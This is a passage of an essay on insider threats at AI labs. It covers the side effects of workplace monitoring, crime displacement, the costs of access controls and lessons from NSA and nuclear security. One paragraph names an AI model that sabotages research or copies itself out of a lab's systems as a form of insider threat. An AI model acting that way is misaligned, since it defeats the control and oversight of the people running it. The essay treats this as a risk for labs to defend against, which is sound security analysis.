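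With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave 25 on average if the principal left them free and 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 20 the result reversed, and controlled agents gave 25 while the others gave 17. Control offended people in both cases, but only the higher minimum constrained them enough to make up for it. Falk and Kosfeld (2004) reported in *Distrust*, an earlier version of the work, that most principals chose not to impose a minimum and did better on average as a result.

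The effect has not always reappeared at full strength. In three repetitions of the low and medium minimums, with 364 participants, control mostly had small negative effects. Yet in a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces, the same participants said that control would reduce their motivation, much as people had in the original research. Their answers were a poor guide to how they behaved under control, which is another reason for caution about security surveys.

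*Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* (Chase Thiel and colleagues, 2022, available from EQ Consultants) is more worrying for a security team, because it covers rule-breaking and not just effort. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those whose employers monitored them were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Employers may monitor people more closely where misconduct is already common, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were being watched cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave morality to whoever is watching.

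This conflicts with the restaurant results, and the kind of monitoring may explain why. The restaurant software checked for particular scams, and managers who saw its reports could cut an employee's hours or fire them. In Thiel's experiment, people were under general surveillance during a short task, and their careers weren't at stake. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has compared the two kinds of monitoring on the same workforce.

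Across many studies, the harm from monitoring looks real but small. Rudolf Siegel and colleagues (2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of 0.09 between electronic monitoring and misconduct at work. Monitoring therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misconduct. It was also linked to slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction, and had almost no relation to performance.

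Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder (2016) ran an experiment that separates theft from other kinds of retaliation. They hired students to identify euro coins and told some to expect checks for mistakes. Checking improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, and the checked students were less punctual. About one student in ten stole coins whether or not they were checked. If a lab's researchers react similarly, heavy monitoring is more likely to reduce their goodwill than to make them steal.

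Some controls cause less resentment than others. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, predicted that the hidden costs would shrink when people regarded a control as legitimate, either because it was not aimed at one particular person or because it protected something that already belonged to the principal. Their experiments supported this. In another variation on the game, the cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

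An egress limit on model weights meets these conditions fairly well. It covers everyone from the newest engineer to the chief executive, protects the lab's own property, and does not require recording what anyone types. Software that scores each employee's behaviour for signs of disloyalty is much easier to take personally. A lab that exempts its executives from a rule loses part of this advantage and leaves a gap in its defences.

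### Making people want to stay honest

Employers can also try to increase loyalty directly. In 2016 Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT argued in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* that security programmes rely too much on restricting and punishing people. They recommended making staff feel supported, for instance through fair treatment, help with problems and managers who recognise good work. In a small survey of organisations with insider-threat programmes, those that gave staff more support reported fewer deliberate incidents.

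CERT presented this work as exploratory, and it cannot establish the direction of causation, because a string of thefts may itself make a company a less supportive place to work. The result is also somewhat at odds with the South African survey, which found no significant link between attachment to the company and attitudes. But it is consistent with the call-centre experiment, which measured conduct, and with Jerald Greenberg's factory study, in which theft rose less when managers explained a pay cut properly.

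How a company pays people can matter as much as how well it treats them. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List tested several pay schemes on more than 80 call-centre workers, who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Workers paid according to their rank among colleagues were more productive than those on a fixed wage, but they also cheated and sabotaged each other considerably more. An unexpected bonus reduced the misconduct. AI labs do something similar to the ranking scheme when they make teams compete for computing power or credit, and a researcher who loses may have both a grievance and results that another lab would want.

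Positive incentives probably work best on the large group of employees who are neither incorruptible nor determined to steal. They are unlikely to change the mind of someone who joined to spy, and a rival can still outbid a generous employer.

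## Do blocked insiders turn to other targets or methods?

The restaurant chains that installed theft-detection software benefited, but if dishonest servers moved to restaurants where stealing was easier, those restaurants lost money. A blocked insider at an AI lab may not even have to change jobs. An engineer who can't copy the model weights may be able to copy the training code, photograph a screen, or describe a method over the phone.

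### Why a blocked crime may not move

Displacement takes six forms. The definitions below follow CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, an article from a British research centre on security threats. The lab examples are invented.

| What changes | Name | Example at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Spatial | An employee copies files at a small branch office because headquarters has better controls |
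| Time | Temporal | An engineer copies files a year before resigning, to avoid the review of leavers |
| Target | Target | A thief takes training code instead of weights |
| Method | Tactical | A thief photographs a document instead of uploading it |
| Offence | Functional | An angry employee sabotages a project instead of leaking its plans |
| Offender | Perpetrator | A foreign agency that can't get its own agent hired pays an existing employee |

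The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* argues that offenders switch to a new crime only when it is worth the risk and effort, and often it isn't. Most offenders know only a few places and ways of stealing, so an unfamiliar target means learning new skills and taking risks they can't judge. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one instead. Critics who think displacement is inevitable assume that offenders have a fixed drive to commit crime, or a fixed income to earn from it.

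In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target after being blocked. Offenders tend not to know how far a new measure reaches, which helps explain diffusion of benefits. An employee who hears that a colleague was caught copying files from one repository may assume the lab monitors all of them.

These arguments apply less well to employees than to burglars. A burglar may know only a few streets, but an engineer knows the lab's code, tools and people, and perhaps the habits of its security team. The skills needed to copy model weights are also enough to copy code. Ignorance of the alternatives and the effort of switching to them will therefore restrain an insider less, unless compartmentation has kept those alternatives out of reach. But an employee risks losing a good job with every new attempt.

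### What the evaluations found

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures in which researchers had looked for displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations covered more than one form, which produced 572 observations.

| What might change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
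|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The bottom row, which criminologists often quote as evidence that diffusion is as common as displacement, shows that balance only because it includes the first row. In the other 300 observations, researchers found displacement in 28% and diffusion in 17%. These less encouraging figures are the relevant ones for labs, because an insider is much more likely to change target or method than to move to another neighbourhood.

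They are also the least reliable. Only 49 observations, about 9%, concerned a change of method, and the table has no row for a change of offender. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and that most did not allow a comparison between the crime displaced and the crime prevented. Thirteen evaluations allowed that comparison for displacement to nearby places, and in those, on average, less crime moved than the measure had prevented.

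Researchers usually look for displaced crime just outside the protected area and only for a short time, so they would miss an offender who moved to another city or spent a year learning a new technique. By 2014, they had interviewed offenders in only two such studies, which concerned prostitution and drug dealing. One of the few careful studies of whether offenders change methods followed a scheme that closed off the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars began to enter through the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

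Newer reviews have not filled these gaps. CREST searched for studies published up to March 2021 and found 69 that had tried to measure displacement, of which 38 (55%) found some sign of it. This figure is not comparable with Guerette and Bowers's 26%, because it counts studies and not separate observations. Spatial displacement appeared in 28 of the studies, and a change of offender in one. Of the 33 studies that had tried to measure diffusion, 30 found it. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but researchers may be more inclined to measure diffusion when they already suspect it.

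Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews, most of them about policing, and concluded that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime nearby. There are exceptions, even in policing. *Evaluating place based policing in Amsterdam* (2025) found that calls about crime and disorder fell substantially in the most heavily policed area but not across the whole area that received extra policing, which suggests that the trouble had moved.

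### How much of the gain was lost?

Researchers can express displacement as a share of the crime prevented. The formula for the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes the measure targets, D is the number of crimes that offenders might commit instead, and C is the number in a comparison group without the measure. The letters b and a mean before and after.

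Suppose a company's London office starts blocking uploads to personal accounts, but its Paris office does not. The figures below are invented and show the number of confirmed incidents per year.

| Incidents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| London, uploads to personal accounts (R) | 60 | 24 |
| London, copies to storage drives (D) | 40 | 40 |
| Paris, all confidential files taken (C) | 100 | 80 |

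Some incidents moved from uploads to storage drives, even though the number of copies to drives did not change. Incidents in Paris, which had no new measure, fell by a fifth. If London had followed the same trend, it would have had 48 uploads and 32 copies to drives. The block therefore prevented 24 uploads, and 8 incidents moved to drives. The formula gives 0.1 divided by −0.3, or −0.33, which means a third of the gain was lost. The company still had 16 fewer incidents than it would otherwise have had.

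According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when the measure has reduced the targeted crime, a quotient above 0 indicates diffusion of benefits, one between 0 and −1 indicates that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 indicates that displacement outweighed it. In a scheme to reduce crime in rented housing in Lancashire, crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area. The Center reports a quotient of 0.411 for this scheme, but its own counts give 0.26, a smaller diffusion of benefits.

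With small numbers, the quotient can vary widely by chance. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) proposes a test that subtracts counts instead of dividing them, which makes it possible to calculate a margin of error. If each area in the comparison has about five crimes, a scheme would have to prevent more than 12 before anyone could rule out chance, and a target area with five crimes can't produce a fall that large on its own. Even the eight additional incidents in the London example could be ordinary year-to-year variation.

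A lab could use these methods for common offences, such as sending work files to a personal account. Thefts of model weights will always be too rare to measure this way, so the lab has to judge the risk from how other determined offenders responded to new barriers.

### Four cases in which crime moved

In the mid-2000s British banks replaced signatures with chip and PIN, which combines a chip that is hard to copy with a four-digit number that the customer types in. A stolen card became much less useful in a shop. Annual losses on lost or stolen cards fell from £114.4 million in 2004 to £54.1 million in 2008, according to figures in Electronic Payments International. Over the same period, fraud by phone, internet and mail order, where nobody checks the chip, rose from £150.8 million to £328.4 million. Losses from counterfeit cards fell at first, then rose to £169.8 million, mostly because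 criminals copied British card details onto magnetic stripes and used the copies in countries without chip and PIN.

Displacement doesn't explain the whole increase, because people were also shopping online much more. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* reports that fraud without the card present grew by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping grew by 524%. Fraud therefore grew more slowly than the opportunity for it, although the fraud figure also covers phone and mail orders.

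The substitute methods did not last either. Fraud abroad on British cards fell by 47% in 2009, according to Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets*. PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* reports that total losses fell from about £610 million in 2008 to £365.4 million in 2010. The industry did not attribute the fall to any single cause. The figures suggest that a lab should expect thieves to find the places where an old method still works, though it may take them a few years.

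Airport security is a less reassuring case. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It modeled several kinds of attack together, allowing each to affect the others, and looked for shifts when a new policy began. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges there and, in the long run, increased assassinations.

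The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* says that after metal detectors were introduced, other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of attacks did not fall. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates evidence, summarises a 2006 review of five studies with a similar result. Hijackings fell by about six per period, other attacks rose by about seven, and the net effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they do not independently confirm the result. The totals also count a hijacking with 200 passengers the same as a kidnapping of one person. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015) examined groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived and found a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion.

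The effect of security measures on hijackings seems to have depended on the hijacker's motivation. START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks* reports that, between 1931 and 2003, security measures significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not those by terrorists. This partly conflicts with Enders and Sandler, who found that terrorists hijacked fewer planes and turned to other things. Under either finding, measures that were enough to stop a hijacker who wanted a flight to Cuba were not enough to stop an organised group.

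The best-measured case of a switch in method comes from customs. In 1989 and 1990, inspectors checked goods bound for the Philippines from nine countries before they left port, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or declaring false values. The government cut the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from other countries, which needed no inspection.

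The share of imports that arrived in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the other countries. But the share sent to export processing zones, where factories could import goods without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not detect any net change in use of the methods he could observe. Some of the firms that moved may have begun using the zones legally and no longer needed to smuggle.

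Importers switched more for products with high duties and large volumes. Yang explains this with a model in which each smuggling method has a set-up cost and a risk that grows with the amount smuggled:

profit = V × s − c × s² − F

V is the duty owed on all the goods, s is the share smuggled, c measures how quickly the risk grows, and F is the set-up cost. The most profitable share is V/2c, which gives a profit of V²/4c − F.

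Suppose an importer owes 10 units of duty. With the old method, c is 10 and there is no set-up cost, so the importer smuggles half the goods and makes a profit of 2.5. With an alternative method, c is 8 but set-up costs 1.5, so the importer would make only 1.6. If the government doubles the old method's c to 20, the profit from that method falls to 1.25, and the importer switches to the alternative and smuggles 62.5% of the goods, up from 50%. An importer who owes only 5 units would lose money on the alternative, so they keep the old method and smuggle half as much as before. Stricter enforcement therefore reduces smuggling by small offenders but can lead large ones to smuggle more by another method.

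In the Indonesian villages where the threat of an audit reduced missing road money, officials found another way to benefit, through jobs for their relatives. The auditors examined receipts and roads but did not ask who had been given the jobs. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) found that relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Across the sample, about 30% of households had such work.

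Olken doubts that officials facing an audit hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job well. People with many social ties in the village should have been dependable for similar reasons, but they did not get significantly more of the work. Relatives were also more likely to be in the better-paid jobs. He calls this evidence only suggestive. Even if the hiring was corrupt, the village got some labour for the money, which is better than losing it altogether.

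### Which insiders would switch?

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three factors that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with other targets and methods, and suitable opportunities nearby. Researchers have rarely tested these predictions formally, and nobody has tested them on lab employees, so the judgements in the last column are inferences.

| Insider | Motivation | Skill and alternatives | Likely response to a block |
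|---|---|---|---|
| A departing employee who keeps files | Usually weak: convenience, pride or a small advantage in the next job | Knows the files well and remembers the methods | Mostly gives up, but still takes what is in memory |
| An aggrieved leaker | Strong while the grievance lasts | Needs only one damaging fact and a reporter's number | Leaks a different document, or talks |
| A recruit of a foreign state | Strong and lasting, with money or threats behind it | Has expert help, and can wait | Tries another route, or the state tries another person |

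Most departing employees, like casual shoplifters, will give up if they are blocked. If a prompt stops an upload and says who owns the file, few will buy a camera to photograph it instead. Someone building a company is more likely to persist. Linwei Ding, who took Google's data-centre files, had a stake in a business and investors to impress, so he would have had a reason to try again.

Emotion drives the aggrieved leaker more than profit does. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects such offenders to stop once the situation that provoked them changes, so hearing their complaints fairly may prevent more leaks than tighter access controls. If nobody deals with the grievance, a leaker who is blocked from one document can easily switch to another, because almost any embarrassing document will serve. Such a leaker seems unlikely to steal model weights instead, because weights would do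 little to prove a complaint about management.

For a state's recruit, as for a large importer, the prize justifies a lot of preparation. The recruit may spend a year moving to a better-placed team, and the state can supply equipment and training. A single barrier will not end the attempt, but each new route takes time and gives colleagues another chance to notice. The recruit's options also depend on their job. Someone in finance may have access to supplier contracts but not training code.

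### Where a state might turn

There is no public case of a foreign state failing to steal a lab's weights and then choosing something else. Recent cases show that alternatives exist, but we can only infer which one a state would choose if a lab's security made it give up on the weights.

The closest alternative to stealing model weights is stealing the lab's algorithmic secrets. Ding's conviction in January 2026 shows that he valued such secrets for building a competing business in China, though there is no sign that he took documents because the weights were too hard to reach. An egress limit barely slows this kind of theft, and an insider can pass on some methods in conversation. For a state with its own engineers and chips, a better training method may be more useful than one finished model because it can be reused.

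A state or its companies can also hire the people who know the secrets. In 2025 ByteDance recruited a senior Google researcher to lead research on its AI models, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. These were ordinary job moves, and nobody has accused either person of taking anything. In the OpenAI recorder case, prosecutors also point to a job offer in Saudi Arabia. Like the importers who may have moved legally into the export zones, a state that recruits openly can get much of what it wants without committing a crime. The new employee brings general skill and judgement, but can't bring the weights and may not lawfully pass on trade secrets.

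Another method is distillation, which means training one model on the replies of another. It needs no insider. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are a competitor's accusations against companies, and they do not establish that a government directed the work. Two-party authorisation and controls on the weights file don't stop distillation, because the replies leave the data centre as legitimate traffic. The resulting model may do well on the kinds of question its makers asked and worse on others. The lab can also close suspicious accounts, whereas it can't cut off access to a stolen copy.

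Attackers can get around a lab's own controls through its suppliers and contractors, as in the reported Mythos Preview breach at Anthropic. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, including the names and email addresses of some business customers. Neither incident is known to have exposed model weights. But a customer list can help an attacker write convincing messages, and contractors often work under weaker supervision than staff. States could plausibly target suppliers and contractors more often as labs improve their own security, but this is unproven.

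Finally, a state could steal from a weaker lab. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In their 2025 frameworks, the labs promised different degrees of protection, and a thief who wants a very capable model may not care which company trained it. When only new cars had steering locks, English car thieves switched to older ones. If the second-best model is nearly as good, excellent security at one lab may protect that lab's business without denying the state much. A state can also download models with published weights, such as the two OpenAI released in August 2025, although a lab is unlikely to publish its most capable system.

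A barrier can also change who commits the crime. According to CREST, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security. Some worked for companies at the port and others for government agencies, and they helped smugglers get past checks or gave them information and access cards. By analogy, a lab that keeps hackers out may increase the pressure on its staff, especially the few who can still reach the weights. The lab should therefore expect outsiders to approach these staff more often after it tightens access, and make it easy for staff to report these approaches.

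### When the substitute does less harm

Even a thief who always finds something else to steal may do less damage than before. If d is the share of blocked thefts that move elsewhere, and h is the average harm from the substitute compared with the original, then

share of harm avoided = 1 − d × h

Suppose every state that fails to steal a lab's weights takes some of its research notes instead, and that the notes do 40% as much harm. The lab has still avoided 60% of the harm, even though displacement is complete. If only half the states take the notes, it has avoided 80%. Nobody has measured h, the harm from the alternative relative to the original theft, for an AI lab, and it depends on who is stealing. Research notes might be nearly worthless to a terrorist group that could run a model but not train one, while a rival with a large data centre could do more harm with the notes than with the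 weights, making h greater than 1.

When d × h exceeds 1, the measure makes things worse. That would happen if a foreign agency stopped paying for files and started threatening an engineer's parents. *Displacing corruption* found something similar after a cut in import tariffs. Bribes to evade the tariffs fell by 60%, but officials partly made up for the lost income by extorting importers, and the average bribe rose by 70%.

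Delay has value too, even if the thief eventually succeeds. A determined offender who loses a familiar method has to find another and learn to use it. If a state needs an extra year to steal a model, the lab may already have replaced that model, and it has had another year to find the insider the state recruited.

A lab also has some influence over where blocked people turn. An employee who can't send a failed safety test to a reporter will look for another outlet, and a protected channel to a regulator should be easier to find than a different reporter. An engineer who wants work to show a future employer has less reason to take unpublished results when they leave if the lab publishes a few of its less sensitive ones under their authors' names.

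## What does tight access cost, and whom must a lab still trust?

Controls that delay a thief by a year also take time from honest researchers every day. Staff and managers at OpenAI seem to have disagreed for years about how much of researchers' time these controls should take.

Employees who had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out said they had taken them to top executives and the board, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders facing such competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

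The incentive DePue describes is real. Controls slow a lab down every week, while a theft may never happen or may go unnoticed, and a rival that skips the controls gets ahead. But a lab that skips them to keep its lead loses that lead anyway if a rival gets its best methods.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It also seems to have started giving up some speed. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems and reportedly moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August. How much speed the company loses depends on how long they stay there.

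### Waiting, repeating and not noticing

The most obvious drawback of tight access is that researchers have to wait for approval. If 1,000 researchers each need two approvals a week and wait half an hour for each, the lab loses up to 1,000 hours a week, or the working time of 25 people, though many researchers will do something else while they wait.

Tight access makes duplicated work harder to see. Two teams in separate compartments may run the same failed experiment, each paying for the computing power, because neither can read the other's notes. Errors also last longer when fewer people can read the work. In RAND's invented example, Dr Chen gets only a summary of the training recipe, so she can't notice a mistake in the recipe itself. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, recommends strict limits for sensitive systems but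 looser ones for much of the source code. Engineers who can read more of the code learn faster and fix bugs outside their own jobs. Wide access also makes it harder for an engineer to slip in something inappropriate, so restricting it can weaken security.

Physical rules can restrict research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that keeping weights inside single buildings and using encrypted disks for large transfers may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

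Controls could hurt recruitment most if they exclude whole groups of people. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, US officials considered barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June 2026 executive order after companies objected. Such a rule would have kept many of the labs' researchers from their own work. Milder controls, such as a ban on working from home, might also put off candidates who have other offers, but there seem to be no published figures on this.

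### The few costs that anyone has measured

Google has spent years removing its engineers' direct access to the systems that run its services. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an approach in which every change must come from automation, pass a software check, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record. Czapiński and Wolafka studied a sample of incident reports and estimated that the approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered relevant. The savings were well above the cost of adopting the system.

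They also showed why the number of people with access matters even if nobody is dishonest. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, a team of 14 has about a 1.4% chance of causing at least one. For 1,400 engineers, the chance is over 75%.

Both presenters worked for Google, and they did not publish the figures behind their estimate. The estimate also concerns live services, where much of the work is routine enough to automate, while research is less predictable. Google (2024) requires code to be peer-reviewed before it runs, but concedes that this could slow early work on new systems and experiments on data that isn't sensitive, so it exempts some of that work. An AI lab would find the exemption harder to grant because its experiments often involve the secrets it wants to protect.

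Studies of secrecy in science suggest that it can substantially reduce later work. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that were public from the start with genes that the company Celera sequenced first and restricted for up to two years. Later research and product development on Celera's genes was roughly 20% to 30% lower. Those restrictions applied to outsiders, though, whereas a lab that divides its work into compartments still lets its own specialists use it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for compartments inside an AI lab.

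### Who still holds the keys

However strict a lab's controls are, someone has to be able to repair them when they fail. Google's engineers normally need a colleague's approval before they can reach a production machine, and their temporary access typically lasts less than a day. The one exception is when the approval system itself locks everyone out. One person can then get in alone using special keys, which are stored offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records everything that person types. Google still has to trust that person, even though it has made such access rare and visible.

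A lab must still trust its security staff, who read the logs and know which alerts exist, and its executives, who can order an exception or make it uncomfortable to refuse one. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may approve a suspicious request because the person asking is a manager or is standing over the engineer's desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent recheck a share of all approvals.

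Two approvers can also collude, and they rarely find each other by chance. About 10% of the cases in a RAND database of insider crimes from 1990 were conspiracies, though those crimes took place in workplaces other than AI labs.

Some administrators are now software. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the lab's systems as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures aimed specifically at it. An AI agent that can change permissions therefore needs the same limits as a human administrator, and the person who instructs it needs the same vetting as one.

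None of this touches what people remember, which goes with them when they change jobs.

### Lessons from guards, banks and spies

Nuclear sites have dealt with the problem for much longer than AI labs have. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear plants, intelligence agencies, banks and elsewhere. It is a good guide to how controls fail, but it can't show how often they fail, because Bunn and Sagan picked cases in which something had gone wrong.

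People trusted to provide security can themselves be the threat. One of the two bodyguards who killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 was her favourite. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in the RAND database. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's records for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A lab should therefore have someone outside the insider-risk team check that team's searches.

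Loyalty doesn't help when someone is under duress. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. If the vault had required a third manager, the thieves might just have kidnapped another family. A compulsory delay would probably have helped more, because the thieves would have had to hold the families for longer without anyone noticing.

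Compartments that protect secrets can also keep people from sharing warnings about a colleague. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombers. His superiors gave him good reviews, partly because a bad one would have made it harder to move him elsewhere. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was watching his messages. At a lab, five teams might each notice one odd thing about an engineer without knowing what the others had seen. Labs that keep research in compartments should still send all reports about conduct to one small team.

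People also stop following rules that waste their time. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They set off alarms, but guards had grown tired of checking because a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Bunn and Sagan cite one expert's guess that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. Abolishing even a few such rules would save researchers some time and make them more willing to obey the rest.

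### When more guards mean less security

Sagan argued earlier, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that adding guards can make a site less safe. A new guard may be the insider who lets the attackers in. Engineers would call this a common-mode error, because one fault defeats all the protection at once. Guards may shirk because they expect colleagues to act. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

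The shirking argument has a simple mathematical form. If each of n guards has a chance p of stopping an attack, then

chance that somebody stops it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Sagan supposed that a lone guard succeeds 75% of the time and that each extra guard lowers every guard's chance of success by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then 84% with two guards, 76% with four, 56% with five and zero with six.

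That collapse depends on how much each extra guard is assumed to weaken the others. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that if each extra guard instead makes colleagues 5% less effective than they were, six guards succeed more than 99% of the time. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption is closer to the truth. He added that hiring in a hurry tends to weaken background checks, but that a larger force can apply a two-person rule, which a small one can't. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for Sagan's first two mechanisms but not for overcompensation.

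When a request goes to a group of ten approvers, each may assume that someone else has read it. A lab can avoid this by sending the request to two named people. A lab that expands its security team quickly should also avoid giving every new member access to all the logs and controls, because people with that access are the most dangerous kind of insider.

### What the NSA changed after Snowden

The best-documented attempt to reduce administrators' power followed Edward Snowden's disclosures. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency responded with some 40 measures, which VOA reported included two-person control of every place where someone could reach data and more frequent screening of administrators' access.

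In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General then examined seven that concerned privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires, and reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

| Measure | What the auditors found |
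|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers according to their tasks | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, but not for all high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
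| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

The agency could not show that it had reduced privileged access, because it had no reliable starting figure. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that it had cut the number of its administrators. But according to the audit, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had before the breach, and it later lost the spreadsheet it had used to count them. The audit also describes how the agency withdrew access from some users and made them reapply, after which the total rose again. A lab that wants to cut access to its weights should first list everyone who can reach them, including people who can grant themselves permission.

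The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The agency replied that it had acted urgently after a serious breach and significantly reduced the risk, but that nobody could eliminate it. Richard Ledgett, a senior NSA official, had similarly told reporters that with trust "there is always a chance that someone will betray you". The auditors accepted that the risk had fallen somewhat.

Later cases give a mixed picture. In August 2016, the month of the audit, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking classified material home for about two decades. In 2017 another contractor, Reality Winner, printed a single secret report and mailed it to a news website. Investigators found that only six people had printed the report, and that only she had emailed the website from her work computer. The logs helped investigators identify her quickly, but only after she had leaked the document.

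### Secrecy and power inside the lab

Compartments that protect research can also hide misconduct. If only five people know how a lab trained its newest model, those five could hide a failed safety test or train the model to serve their own interests, and no other colleague would know enough to object. Executives usually decide who enters a compartment, so they can also leave out the people most likely to complain. Protected reporting channels are little use to employees who never see the problem. The employees who warned about OpenAI's shared code repository knew it was too open because they could look inside it.

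The usual reply is that a lab can keep a secret from most of its staff while showing it to an independent overseer. In two NSA cases, overseers made checks that colleagues without access could hardly have made. In the NSA audit, auditors with access to secret sites inspected the server racks themselves and found that the agency had reported measures as complete when they were not. Insurance Journal's *NSA Watchdog Concluded One Analyst's Surveillance Project Went Too Far* (2022) describes the other case. The agency's own inspector general began investigating the project a month before the first Snowden stories appeared, and the analyst admitted to working in "unknown territory".

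But the public didn't learn of that investigation until nine years later. People with full access had examined and secretly authorised the mass collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled illegal after Snowden revealed it. An overseer who hears only from the organisation may come to share its view of what is acceptable.

A lab would therefore have to give its overseer independence as well as access. The overseer should be able to enter any compartment without notice, and should report to the board and a regulator as well as to the chief executive. Management should not be able to dismiss the overseer on its own. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal on an online forum, includes an oversight body that would tell everyone who works on AI at the company each year how many times leaders had overruled its findings. This would alert staff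 to a problem without revealing the secret. The proposal concerns AI that governments use, but a lab could do the same for its own research.

Oversight also creates a security risk, because an overseer who can see across every compartment is a valuable target. Read-only access in a supervised room would limit the damage. An inspector needs to examine test results and training records but almost never needs a copy of the weights.

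### Grading the roles

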